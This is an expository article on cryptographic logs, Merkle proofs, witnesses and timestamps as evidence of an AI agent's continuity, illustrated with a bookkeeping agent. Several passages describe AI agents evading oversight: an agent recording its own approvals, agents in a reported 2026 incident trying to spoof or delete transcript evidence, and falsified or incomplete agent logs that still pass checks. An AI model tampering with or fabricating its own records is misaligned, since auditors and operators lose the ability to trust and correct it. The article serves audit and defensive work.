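# Cryptographic Logs and Attestation as Proof of an AI System's Continuity and Identity

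## What there is to prove about an AI system over time

Cryptographic logs and remote attestation give outsiders evidence about a computer system they do not control. A cryptographic log is a record structured so that later changes to it can be detected. In remote attestation, hardware signs a statement of what software a machine has loaded. Both methods predate modern AI. Engineers now apply them to AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task over many steps by calling other software. An agent can run for months while almost all of its components change.

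Suppose a firm uses an agent to keep its books. The agent reads invoices, matches them to orders, posts them to the ledger and queues the payments. In January an outside auditor reviews the agent and finds no problems. In June the firm tells the auditor that it is still using the same agent. But the firm restarted the agent in February, moved it to another machine in March, gave it a new model in April, summarised its memory in May to save space, and copied it once in early June. Nothing looks different from outside, since invoices still go in and ledger entries still come out.

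The firm has a practical reason to want the January review to carry over. The US audit standard AS 2201, quoted in guidance from the consultancy Protiviti (2022), lets an auditor conclude that an automated control still works without repeating the previous year's specific tests. Protiviti adds that the general controls around the software must also be working. Its example, an accounting package that checks each invoice against an order, is a simpler case than an agent whose model changed in April.

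*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) lists six claims that operators (the people or organisations that run AI systems) commonly make. One is almost the same as the firm's statement: "The deployed agent is the one we documented." Zhao argues that nobody can check such a claim until someone has specified the policy it refers to, the actions and period it covers, the records needed to settle it, who writes those records, and the rule for deciding. The claim can then be judged supported, contradicted or, if a necessary record is missing, undecidable. Legislation leaves most of this open. Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically, for some uses from December 2027, but Zhao points out that it does not specify which records are needed to settle a given claim. The firm's statement specifies none of the details Zhao lists, and does not make clear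 what "the agent" refers to.

### The parts that can change

At least six parts of the bookkeeping agent can change separately:

- The weights, the billions of numbers that make up the language model. A firm that rents its model from a provider does not hold these at all.
- The system prompt and settings: standing instructions such as "never pay an invoice without a matching order", and values such as the payment limit.
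- The harness and its tools. The harness is the software that runs the agent: it calls the model, carries out the tool calls and usually writes the log.
- The stored memory, here notes on suppliers, past corrections and unfinished work.
- The signing keys, secret numbers with which the agent signs payment orders or log entries.
- The hardware.

People disagree about which of these the word "agent" covers. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, write the lasting agent as P = (I, M, B): an identity record, a memory that includes unfinished work, and a "body" of code, prompts, tools and policies. They treat the model, the harness and the host machine as replaceable. By that reckoning the restart, the move and even the new model leave the agent in place, as long as the firm authorised each step and checked the result. An auditor who spent January testing how the model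 handled awkward invoices may not accept this. Zhao and Zhao do say that they mean identity in a functional sense, and that their results do not establish that the agent behaves the same after a swap. (Whether it would then *be* the same agent is a further question, and a philosophical one.)

Other parts of a system sometimes matter more than the model. To settle the claim about the documented agent, Zhao asks for records that identify the model, the definitions of its tools and every control around it, such as the step where a person approves a payment. A draft documentation standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers only datasets and models and leaves whole systems to future work, so a firm could follow it fully and document nothing about the approval step.

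Losing part of its memory can change how an AI system behaves, even if its weights and prompt stay the same. *Persistent Identity in AI Agents* (2026) describes an assistant that, after a summary has replaced its working context, asks a question the user answered an hour earlier. If the May summary dropped a note that one supplier tends to send every invoice twice, the bookkeeping agent may start paying that supplier double.

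### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short fixed-length fingerprint of data. The widely used SHA-256 function turns any input, whether one word or a year's ledger, into 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello", with a capital, begins 185f8db3, and the remaining characters are just as different. NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012) calls such functions secure because it is infeasible to find data that produces a given hash, or two different pieces of data with the same hash.

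In January the auditor can hash the agent's system prompt and record the 64-character result, then hash the file again in June. If the two values match, every character of the prompt is the same. If they differ, the prompt has changed, but the hashes don't show whether someone moved a comma or added a payment rule. The test also depends on where the auditor kept the January value, because if it was on the firm's own disk, the firm could have replaced both the prompt and the value.

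Anyone can compute a hash, so showing who produced the data takes a digital signature. The signer makes a pair of linked keys, keeps the private key secret and hands out the public key. RSA, one of the three techniques in NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), can be illustrated with small numbers. Suppose the public key is the pair (33, 3) and the private key is 7. To sign data whose hash is 4, the agent computes 4⁷ = 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. The auditor, who knows only the public key, cubes 16 to get 4,096, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4, which matches the hash, so the signature is valid. If someone had altered the data so that its hash was 5, the check would fail. Anyone can factor 33 into 3 × 11 and work out the private key, but real keys use numbers of more than 600 digits, and nobody has published a practical way to factor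 those.

According to NIST's *Digital Signatures* overview, a valid signature provides assurance that the claimed signer signed the data and that the data has not changed since. The first assurance holds only while the private key stays private, because the signature shows only that some holder of the key signed. If the June copy of the bookkeeping agent included the key, the auditor cannot tell the copy's signatures from the original's.

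The auditor also has to know whose public key it is. Suppose the firm sends a signed log and, in the same package, the key to check it with. A successful check then shows only that the package agrees with itself, because anyone can make a fresh pair of keys and sign an invented history. The IETF draft *The Agent Record* (2026), a proposal posted with the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, therefore requires that at least one key reach the verifier by some route that the package does not control. (A verifier is anyone who checks a record without having been present when the events took place; here it is the auditor.)

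"Infeasible" is a judgement based on known attacks, and new attacks can overturn it. NIST is phasing out an older hash function, SHA-1, by the end of 2030, after researchers announced a serious attack on it in 2005. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a structural weakness in HAWK, a candidate signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*. The three quantum-resistant standards that NIST completed in 2024 were not affected. The risk of new attacks hardly matters for a six-month history, but it would matter for books that a firm has to keep for decades.

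### Six properties that people run together

Someone who calls a log "verified" or "tamper-proof" may mean any of six properties, and a log can have one without the others.

*Integrity* means that the data has not changed since it was written. Comparing the January and June hashes tests only this, so a prompt that contained a mistake from the start would still pass.

*Time and order* concern when an entry was made and what came before it. In Zhao's teaching example, a firm's policy requires a person to approve an email before an agent sends it. One server logs the approval at 10:02:11 and the mail gateway logs delivery at 10:02:15, so compliance depends on a four-second difference. A dishonest bookkeeper might falsify the date more crudely, by approving a payment in June and dating the approval March.

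*Completeness* means that every event got into the record. Zhao notes that financial auditors distinguish it from occurrence, which means that the recorded events happened. A payment that never reached the log leaves no damaged entry for anyone to find. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026), a design for protected agent logs, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals and protects only the events that reach the recorder.

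*Freshness* means the state in use is the latest one. Suppose the March machine fails in June and the firm restarts the agent from a March backup. Every file is genuine and every hash matches, but the agent has lost three months of corrections. Restarting from an old but genuine saved state is called a rollback, and it can happen through carelessness as easily as through fraud.

*Uniqueness* means that no second copy is running. Zhao and Zhao observe that if someone copies an agent's directory to two servers, both copies contain the same identifier. Both may also be fresh. In the bookkeeping case, the original and its clone could each pay the same invoice, each with the right memory, the right key and a correct entry in its own log.

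*Truth* means that the record matches what happened. An agent may log "1,200 euros paid" when the bank has rejected the transfer. That entry is false even if it is intact, correctly dated and unique. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) make the same point about web data in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*. A system can prove that a weather report came from a particular site without proving that it rained in New York.

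*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang et al., 2026) sorts the faults in an agent's record into omissions, rewrites and fabrications. An omission breaks the record's completeness, and a fabrication breaks its truth. Whether a rewrite breaks integrity depends on when it happens. If someone changes a logged "test failed" to "test passed" a week later, the entry loses its integrity. If the test failed but the harness logged "test passed" in the first place, the entry keeps its integrity but is false.

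### Who might cheat

The value of a proof depends on who might try to defeat it, and the people who can influence the bookkeeping agent control quite different things.

An outside intruder controls whatever the break-in reaches. Bindschaedler and colleagues assume an attacker who takes over the agent's host and can then edit, delete or reorder log entries, or show different histories to different people (a split view). They do not guarantee that entries the system writes after the takeover are true. The break-in need not be sophisticated, because most agents keep a plain log file, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), and a malicious tool or add-on can overwrite it.

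The operator, here the firm, controls far more: the machines, the storage, the backups, the prompt and normally the harness. It could run a cheaper model than the one it names. Allen and colleagues write that it is not uncommon for organisations to run, or at least be suspected of running, a different program from the one they claim. The firm could also delete the record of an embarrassing payment, or restore a backup without disclosing it. The IETF draft acknowledges that an operator with full control can make an agent do anything, and aims only to make the operator's interference hard to deny.

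The log's keeper may be the firm or an outside service. A dishonest keeper can refuse an entry, drop one, or give the auditor one version and the bank another. If the agent signs its own entries, the keeper cannot invent new ones in the agent's name without the agent's signing key.

The agent chooses what it reports, and if its tools let it write files, it may also be able to change its own memory or log. Zhao remarks that agents often record their own approvals. If the bookkeeping agent did this, its log could contain the entry "approved by the finance director" with no evidence beyond the agent's own claim.

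Finally, someone with physical access to the hardware, such as a data-centre technician, can take out a drive, copy it, or put an older one back. The firm could then have a rolled-back agent or a second copy without knowing it. Such a person may also be able to extract the signing key. According to the IETF draft, until a stolen key is cancelled, nobody can tell the thief's signatures from the agent's.

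In practice, the firm that runs the agent often also owns the machine and stores the log, so a proof that protects only against intruders does little for an auditor who doubts the firm. The usual software does not help much. Dai and colleagues examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that in every one, only the harness wrote the record. Only two of the approaches surveyed in *Auditable Agents* (2026) offered any record that would show tampering.

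In its June statement, the firm thus makes a separate claim about each of the five changes and also claims that there were no others.

| Since January | Parts affected | What a proof would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Restart (February) | None, if all went well | Integrity: the same prompt, code and memory came back. Freshness: they were the latest versions. Uniqueness: the old process had stopped. |
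| Move to another machine (March) | Hardware, perhaps keys | Integrity: nothing changed on the way. Freshness: the new machine received the latest state. Order: the old machine stopped before the new one started. Uniqueness: nothing still runs on the old one. |
| New model (April) | Weights | Time and order: which ledger entries came from which model. Truth: the model in the record is the one that ran. |
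| Memory summarised (May) | Stored memory | Integrity: the old notes survive unaltered for comparison. Completeness: which notes the summary left out. Truth: what remains agrees with the old notes. |
| One copy (June) | Everything except the original hardware, perhaps including keys | Time and order: when the two histories parted. Uniqueness: only one of the two still acts for the firm. Completeness: the record covers what both have done. |
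| No other change | Any | Completeness: the record covers every change over the whole six months. |

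## Hash-chained logs, checkpoints and witnesses

Most agents keep a plain log file, which shows no trace if someone changes an old entry. Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026), in *NovaFabric*, read the official documentation of eleven dedicated tracing tools in June 2026 and found none that protects its stored records cryptographically. Nearly all the remedies depend on putting a small piece of data beyond the firm's control before the firm has a reason to change it.

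### Linking entries by their hashes

In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. The usual formula is

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ i ‖ mᵢ)

where H is the hash function, i is the entry's number, mᵢ is its content, and ‖ means placing pieces of data end to end. The chain starts from an agreed value h₀, such as zero. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, uses this construction in the log of a gateway that approves or refuses an agent's tool calls. To check the log, a program recomputes every hash from the start and reports the first entry that fails.

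SHA-256 values are too long to follow by eye, so this example uses a toy hash function. It multiplies the previous hash by 10, adds the entry number and the amount in euros, and takes the remainder after dividing by 97. The bookkeeping agent logs four payments, and someone later changes the second from 450 euros to 540.

| Entry | Payment | Calculation | Hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
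| 1 | 1,200 | 0 + 1 + 1,200 = 1,201 | 37 | 37 |
| 2 | 450 (changed to 540) | 370 + 2 + 450 = 822 | 46 | 39 |
| 3 | 980 | 460 + 3 + 980 = 1,443 | 85 | 15 |
| 4 | 300 | 850 + 4 + 300 = 1,154 | 87 | 66 |

Anyone who recomputes the second hash now gets 39, while the log still has 46. If the forger replaces the 46 with 39, entry 3 fails instead, because its hash should now be 15. Every hash from the changed entry onwards is wrong. (The toy function is easy to cheat, since adding 97 euros to a payment leaves its hash the same. Nobody knows how to find such a substitute for SHA-256.)

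The method works only if every program turns a given entry into the same bytes. If one program writes an amount as 1200 and another writes it as 1200.0, the hashes will differ even though nobody has tampered with the entry. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a draft standard for agent logs, therefore prescribes one way to write each record in JSON, a common text format. Bindschaedler and colleagues chose a binary format for Agent Flight Recorder, partly because JSON doesn't fix number formats or the order of fields.

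A bare chain cannot detect two kinds of cheating. The firm can delete entries from the end. If it deletes entry 4, the remaining hashes, 37, 46 and 85, are still correct. It can also rewrite the chain by changing entry 2 and recomputing the hashes from there on. The new hashes, 37, 39, 15 and 66, pass every check. At Sharif's figure of about 0.11 milliseconds to encode and hash a record, recomputing a million entries takes less than two minutes.

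An auditor who wrote down the number 87 when the log had four entries would catch either cheat, because that value depends on all four payments and the firm cannot produce a different history that leads to it. Signing the latest hash with the agent's key does not replace the auditor's copy, because the firm normally controls that key and can also sign the rewritten version.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested a hash chain by tampering with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. Using the chain alone, their verifier detected edits and deletions at nine positions but missed them at the last event, because no later event linked to it. Adding hashes over batches of events let the verifier detect tampering there too. However, the simulated attacker did not recompute the later hashes. An attacker who recomputed them and also replaced the batch hashes would have escaped detection at all ten positions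 unless somebody held a copy elsewhere.

### Keys that the machine destroys

An intruder who takes over the agent's machine finds the log and whatever key protects it. Forward-secure logging limits the damage by having the machine destroy its old keys. The machine and the auditor start with a shared secret key, K₁. The machine uses K₁ to compute a tag for entry 1, a short value that nobody can produce without the key. It then hashes K₁ to get K₂, erases K₁, tags entry 2 with K₂, and so on.

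An intruder who arrives after entry 3 finds only K₄. Hash functions cannot feasibly be run backwards, so the intruder cannot compute K₃, K₂ or K₁ from K₄ and cannot make valid tags for altered versions of the first three entries. The auditor, who kept K₁, can derive every later key and check every tag. Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee first formally defined this property for logs. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a method that needs little computation and also encrypts the entries, so the intruder cannot read the earlier ones either.

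The intruder may be an AI agent. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) reports that investigators documented attempts to spoof, edit or delete transcript evidence in the 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Forward security gives only partial protection against truncation. Suppose entry 3 records the break-in and the intruder wants to remove it. The intruder cannot write a harmless replacement because K₃ no longer exists, and any new entry made with K₄ would show that entry 3 is missing. But the intruder can still end the log at entry 2. To notice this, the auditor needs a reason to expect more entries, such as a rule that the agent writes one every hour even when idle. Some later designs combine all the tags into one running tag and erase the separate ones. An intruder then holds a tag for entries 1 to 3 and cannot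 work out the tag for entries 1 and 2 alone.

None of this stops the firm itself from forging the log. It set up the machine, so it can keep a copy of K₁, derive all the later keys and compute valid tags for an invented history. Having the auditor choose K₁ makes no difference if the firm can read it off the machine on the first day. The auditor also shares the key and could have made the tags, so a judge cannot tell from them which side wrote a disputed entry. Versions that use public-key signatures solve that problem, but a firm that kept the first private key can still forge the whole log.

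### Short proofs from a tree of hashes

Checking a plain chain means hashing every entry. Sharif estimates that a very active agent writes 10,000 records a day, each of at least 500 to 800 bytes. Such an agent reaches a million records in 100 days, and an auditor who wanted to confirm one payment would have to obtain and hash half a gigabyte or more. A Merkle tree makes the proof far shorter. It hashes the entries, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, the root, covers everything. For seven entries it looks like this:

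```
                H1-7
              /      \
       H1-4              H5-7
      /    \            /    \
  H1-2      H3-4      H5-6    \
  /  \      /  \      /  \     \
H1    H2  H3    H4  H5    H6    H7
```

H1 to H7 are the hashes of the seven entries. H1-2 is the hash of H1 and H2 joined together, H1-4 is the hash of H1-2 and H3-4 joined together, and the root is H1-7. The log's keeper signs the root together with the number of entries, and this signed statement is called a checkpoint.

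An *inclusion proof* shows that an entry is in the log. Suppose the auditor has the checkpoint for seven entries and a copy of entry 3. The firm supplies three hashes: H4, H1-2 and H5-7. The auditor then

1. hashes entry 3 to get H3,
2. joins H3 with H4 and hashes them to get H3-4,
3. joins H1-2 with H3-4 and hashes them to get H1-4,
4. joins H1-4 with H5-7 and hashes them, and compares the result with the root in the checkpoint.

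If the two match, the log contains entry 3 exactly as the auditor has it, even though the auditor has not seen any of the other six entries.

The most important proof for a six-month history is the *consistency proof*, which shows that a later log extends an earlier one. Suppose the auditor kept a checkpoint from January, when the log had three entries and its root was the hash of H1-2 and H3. In June the firm presents a checkpoint for seven entries and supplies H1-2, H3, H4 and H5-7. The auditor joins and hashes H1-2 and H3, and checks that the result is January's root. The auditor then computes H3-4 from H3 and H4, hashes H1-2 with H3-4 to get H1-4, and checks that hashing H1-4 with H5-7 gives June's root. Both roots depend on H1-2 and H3, so if the firm had altered any of the first three entries after January, no set of hashes would pass both checks.

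These proofs stay small as the log grows, because doubling the log adds only one hash. A tree over a million entries has about 20 levels, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. An inclusion proof takes about 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or about 640 bytes, and a consistency proof is about as long.

Seyedkazemi Ardebili traces the history of these methods. Haber and Stornetta were the first to link hashes in a chain, in order to date documents. Crosby and Wallach designed trees that give short proofs of membership and consistency. Certificate Transparency, published as an internet specification in 2013, applied such trees across the web. It logs certificates, the signed statements by which a browser recognises a website's public key, so that a site's owner can discover certificates issued without permission.

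### Split views and witnesses

A firm can keep two logs and still give valid consistency proofs for both. Suppose the January checkpoint covers three entries. In June the firm shows the auditor a log of seven entries, in which entry 5 is an embarrassing payment to a director's relative. It shows the bank a log of the same length, but with an ordinary purchase as entry 5. Both logs extend January's, so the auditor and the bank each receive a valid consistency proof. They would find the discrepancy only by comparing checkpoints, which would have different roots for the same number of entries. Because the firm signed both checkpoints, together they would prove that it had cheated.

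"Certificate Transparency" identifies this risk and calls for users to compare the checkpoints they receive, but leaves the method to future work. According to Seyedkazemi Ardebili, Syta and colleagues supplied the missing mechanism by proposing independent witnesses. A witness stores the last checkpoint it signed for each log. When the firm presents a newer one, the witness requires a consistency proof and countersigns if the proof is valid. Verifiers accept only checkpoints with enough countersignatures. In the example, a witness that has signed the auditor's version will refuse to sign the bank's, because it has already signed a different root for seven entries.

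A witness stores one checkpoint for each log and checks a few hundred bytes at a time, so it needs very little computing power, and it doesn't need access to the invoices. But somebody has to recruit witnesses who are independent of the firm and keep them online.

Witnesses may also collude with the firm. Suppose there are three witnesses, and the auditor and the bank each accept any version of the log that two witnesses have signed. One corrupt witness is then enough for a split view. The firm gets one honest witness to sign the auditor's version and the other honest witness to sign the bank's, and the corrupt witness signs both.

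In general, if f of a log's n witnesses are corrupt and verifiers require k signatures, a split view is impossible when 2k > n + f. Two conflicting versions need 2k signatures between them. Honest witnesses sign only one version each, so they supply at most n − f signatures, while corrupt witnesses can sign both and supply up to 2f. Requiring four signatures out of five withstands two corrupt witnesses, but the log gets no new valid checkpoints whenever two witnesses are offline.

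If every witness colludes, countersignatures provide no assurance, and the auditor can rely only on its own saved checkpoints. January's checkpoint will still expose any change to January's entries, but it will not reveal that the bank received a different version of June's entries.

### Timestamps and blockchain anchors

A witness's signature confirms the order of checkpoints but not necessarily their dates. For dates, the firm can use a trusted timestamping service that follows the RFC 3161 standard. The firm sends the service a hash and receives a signed token containing the hash and the current time. The token proves that the hashed data existed by that time.

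A timestamp token by itself gives only a latest possible date for an entry. If the firm also puts each token into the chain, later entries get an earliest possible date too, because their hashes depend on a token that nobody could have known before the service issued it. That would expose the bookkeeper who backdates a June approval to March, because the approval comes after May's token in the chain.

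According to Sharif, a timestamp request takes 50 to 200 milliseconds, while hashing and signing a record takes about 2 milliseconds, so Sharif recommends batching requests. Timestamps do little to prevent split views, because the service stamps whatever hash it receives. The firm can have two conflicting histories stamped on the same day and decide later which one to show.

A blockchain anchor puts the hash on a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly. Agent Flight Recorder anchors events in batches. It hashes each batch's Merkle root together with the previous batch's hash, so a missing batch leaves a visible gap. Only the resulting 32-byte hash and a pointer to the previous one go on the ledger. If two anchors have the same batch number and identity, the earlier one counts and the later one is evidence of cheating. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' tests, anchoring exposed a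 second version of the log in all ten trials, while the configurations without it exposed none.

Anchoring less often saves money but leaves more events exposed to tampering. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computation used by 100 anchors on a test network and projected prices for 100,000 events. With an anchor every 100 events, the total would be $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain and $2.30 on a "layer 2" network, a cheaper system that settles its transactions on Ethereum. Anchoring every 10 events would multiply both figures by ten. Between anchors, an intruder can rewrite the newest entries. With batches of 100, that window lasts up to 100 seconds at one event a second. For a bookkeeping agent that logs one event a minute, it lasts up to 100 minutes, unless the firm anchors at fixed time intervals.

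Brömme points out that the order of anchors on a public blockchain can reflect fees, batching and network delays, so it does not establish the order in which agents acted. A firm can delay an anchor while it edits the log. It can also anchor two histories under two identities, so the verifier needs another way to learn which identity is real. The ledger holds only hashes, so if the firm loses or withholds the entries, the auditor can prove that a log existed but cannot learn what was in it.

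Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that only a blockchain lets disputing parties avoid agreeing in advance on whom to trust. That is true of the ledger, but the parties must still agree on the identity behind the anchors. They did not test timestamps or witnessed logs, and they accept that these may be cheaper and simpler where an auditor is already in place. The bookkeeping firm has an auditor, who could keep a monthly checkpoint on file. With a few witnesses so that the bank can rely on it too, this would give most of the benefit without a blockchain.

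### Erasing data without breaking the chain

A log that nobody can alter may conflict with privacy law. If a sole trader who supplies the firm invokes the right to erasure under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the firm may have to delete personal details from an entry on which every later hash depends.

Kodathala solves this by keeping the details out of the hash. The aiAuthZ log stores message texts, tool arguments and results encrypted. Each row's hash covers the gateway's decision and a hash of the content, not the content itself. When the retention period ends, the system clears the encrypted details, marks the row as redacted and adds an entry recording the redaction. The row itself stays, so all the hashes still match. An auditor can confirm that the gateway approved entry 2 on a certain day, but nobody can recover the supplier's name from the row.

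Even after the details are erased, someone who suspects that the entry read "450 euros to J. Smith" can check by hashing that phrase and comparing the result with the remaining digest. The standard defence is to add a long random number to the details before hashing, then erase the number along with the details.

In Sharif's draft, by contrast, each hash covers the whole previous record, so erasing a record breaks the next link. The system leaves a "tombstone" containing the original record's hash so that verifiers can accept the break. However, nobody can check the original signature any more, because the text it covered no longer exists. The chain also does not protect the tombstone's wording, so the firm could change the stated reason for a deletion without breaking a link.

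Agent Flight Recorder encrypts each event with its own key, so that an auditor who is investigating three events out of a thousand can receive three keys and no more. Erasure is clumsier. The system derives the event keys from a key for the whole batch, and deleting one event's key achieves nothing while the batch key exists. The firm has to destroy the batch key or re-encrypt the events that it wants to keep. (By the paper's formulas, it could even recompute the batch key from a master secret, so that would have to go too.)

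### What the 2026 loggers add and cost

Agent Flight Recorder is the most thoroughly measured of the new agent loggers. Each record has eight parts: the action the model proposed, the policy checks, any human approval, the command that ran, its effects, the sources and environment the agent drew on, the versions of the agent's code, and any other agent that delegated the task. It leaves out the model's reasoning, in part because reasoning traces vary between models and some providers forbid logging them.

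The full system adds little time or storage. In tests on one computer with 10,000 artificial events, it took a median of 47.6 microseconds per event, compared with 20.3 for plain logging, and storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes per event. The protection therefore adds about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes per event, although the paper's abstract presents the totals as the increase. About one event in a hundred took around 30 milliseconds because the system was signing an anchor. Bindschaedler and colleagues also replayed 38 events from real coding agents, where the full system added about 14 microseconds. A single call to a language model takes a second or more, so none of this would slow the bookkeeping agent noticeably.

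The fixed structure also helps investigators. In one simulated incident, a text search of the plain log for safety checks returned 79 matches, of which only one was relevant. A search on the structured field returned only the relevant one.

NovaFabric packs a whole agent run into a file, signs it, adds an RFC 3161 timestamp and records it in a Merkle log with witnesses. It can also attach a signed statement that it removed passwords and similar secrets. In tests, it removed all 14 types of planted secret and left nine harmless decoys unchanged. Verification rejected all three kinds of tampering that Seyedkazemi Ardebili tried.

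The system was slow under load. In a trial with 314 machines, it lost no files but could accept only about 62 a second, and the slowest 1% waited nearly 27 seconds. No third party has yet used the procedure meant to let outsiders verify a run. Seyedkazemi Ardebili also acknowledges that whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record that passes every later check.

aiAuthZ is mainly an access-control system, and its log is a by-product. Because the log sits on a machine to which the agent has no credentials, a manipulated agent cannot rewrite it. But the gateway logs only the calls that go through it. In tests with two agent systems whose built-in tools were still switched on, the model used those tools and never consulted the gateway.

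### Draft formats for agent logs

If every firm invents its own log format, auditors need a different tool for each. Several people have therefore posted drafts with the IETF. Each draft expires after six months unless its author renews it.

Some of the drafts build on SCITT, an architecture that is further along than they are. The IETF published it in June 2026 as RFC 9943, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026). An issuer signs a statement, and a transparency service logs it and returns a receipt that others can check. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) applies the architecture to agents and gives the log to an independent custodian. *AGTP Transparency Log Protocol* (Hood, 2026) combines SCITT receipts with a log modelled on Certificate Transparency. *PALA-1 Audit Records* (Sparysh and Verteletskyi,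 2026) makes the use of a transparency service optional. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) concentrates on a common format for conversations.

Stone (2026), in *AIVS*, proposes a single file that contains the log, a signature, the public key and a small program to check them all. The hash of each row covers only seven fields: the row number, session, type of action, tool, cost of the action, time and previous hash. Stone deliberately leaves the inputs and outputs out of the chain so that people can shorten or redact them freely. However, someone could then change the payee or amount of a logged payment, and the chain and signature would still verify. The draft also describes stored program code as cryptographic proof of what ran, although the code and its hash are among the inputs that the chain leaves out. A dishonest sender could also bundle a checking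 program that always reports success, so an auditor would be safer using the separate copy that Stone offers.

| Draft | Author | Main provisions | Date and expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Audit Trail | Sharif | Chain over whole records; optional signatures and timestamps | August 2026; 19 February 2027 |
| AIVS | Stone | Chain over seven fields; optional signature; bundled checking program | September 2026; 8 March 2027 |
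| AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT | Emirdag | Signed record of each important action; independent custodian keeps the log | April 2026; 15 October 2026 |
| AGTP Transparency Log Protocol | Hood | Append-only log on the Certificate Transparency model; SCITT receipts | May 2026; 27 November 2026 |
| PALA-1 Audit Records | Sparysh and Verteletskyi | Frozen record format; latest chain hash may go to a transparency service | September 2026; 7 March 2027 |
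| Verifiable Agent Conversation Records | Birkholz and colleagues | Common format for session details and messages | February 2026; 29 August 2026 |

Sharif's latest version requires the logger in high-risk systems to write one record before any payment goes out and another afterwards. The earlier version allowed a log written entirely after the event, which cannot show that any check came before the payment. The logger itself still labels each record as "before" or "after", so an auditor who doubts the label needs a timestamp and the bank's own records.

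The bookkeeping agent's log has a more serious gap between sessions. Sharif's chain starts afresh each session, and the first record must not contain a previous hash. If the firm restarts the agent every night, it can delete all of 14 March's records without breaking a link. Stone lets each file include the previous file's hash but does not require it. An auditor who wants to follow the agent from January to June should ask for that link, or for regular checkpoints that cover all sessions.

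## Why an intact log can still be incomplete or false

Regular checkpoints would let the auditor catch a firm that deleted the records of 14 March, but they would not reveal a payment that the harness never logged that day. A hash chain also protects a false entry from later changes just as it protects a true one.

### Valid chains over false records

Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the log of aider, an open-source coding agent, and made the program falsify that log as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model had never produced. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

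Logs can also be incomplete when nobody is cheating. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts one tool call per turn. When the model sends three in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply, asks for a single call, and logs neither the reply nor the rejection. It does the same when a call contains an argument it does not accept. Dai and colleagues ran the released version 28 times with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and 19 of the logs looked complete but lacked tool calls the model had made. Remote attestation, the subject of the next section, would not have exposed the problem, because the software was exactly what its developers had published.

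If the bookkeeping agent's harness worked this way, the model might request payment of a genuine invoice and a suspicious one in the same reply. The harness would refuse, the model would then request only the genuine payment, and the log would show only that second request. No improper payment would be made, but an auditor checking whether the model ever attempts one would miss the attempt.

Dai and colleagues found that 33 of 365 unaltered logs from five agents would mislead a reader, and nearly all of the 33 came from SWE-agent. A reader cannot tell from a log itself whether it is one of them.

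Their audit of sixteen agent frameworks found that the harness was the only writer in every case. It also graded what each framework keeps. Thirteen keep no audit record that stays unaltered. The other three keep a log that the framework only adds to, and one of those has a checksum that the framework computes itself. Language models did the grading and had to quote a file and line for each verdict. Models from two companies agreed on fifteen of the sixteen frameworks, and human judges settled the last. The audit covered only frameworks with public source code, so it excluded closed products such as Claude Code.

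### What readers notice

Dai and colleagues tested whether three language models and human volunteers could spot false logs by reading them. The logs came from 140 runs in which five coding agents each worked through fourteen tasks twice. Readers also received the output of a test that failed before the run and the code changes at the end, both of which came from outside the harness.

With the logs, the three models correctly named the fault the agent had been working on in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with 17% or less when they saw only the final code.

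Detecting tampering was much harder. The researchers copied 115 of the logs and removed, changed or added one item in each copy. They refined the method until a strong model comparing both versions side by side did no better than chance at picking the altered one, so the results apply to careful tampering. Each reader then judged one version at a time.

| Reader | Altered logs called altered | Genuine logs called altered |
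|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Human volunteers (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Gemini also rejected two in five genuine logs, which makes its 85% less impressive. The volunteers were acquaintances of the researchers, and professional auditors might do better.

Claude and DeepSeek could barely tell logs with a missing reply from honest ones when asked whether logs from the aider test were faithful. Claude rejected 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply and 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek rejected 8 of the 14 and 11 of 14 honest ones. Claude flagged all 14 fabricated sentences when asked the same question, but when asked only what had happened in the run, it quoted the fabricated sentence as the agent's own report every time.

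The models also overstated the quality of their evidence. They had to quote passages to support their answers and mark which answers rested on something other than the agent's own words. Compared with a mechanical check of who wrote each passage, Claude overstated the share of such answers by 18 percentage points, DeepSeek by 46 and Gemini by 55. An auditor who uses a model to review logs should therefore check separately who wrote the passages the model relies on.

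Stronger models will probably catch more clumsy edits, but no reader can recover a payment from a log that contains no trace of it.

### Two histories with the same log

Zhao turns that limit into a proof. Take the claim that the finance director approved every payment the agent made in March, and consider two possible histories:

- In history A, the agent made three payments, of 1,200, 450 and 980 euros, and the director approved each of them.
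- In history B, the agent made the same three payments and also paid 2,600 euros that the director never approved. The harness did not log the fourth payment.

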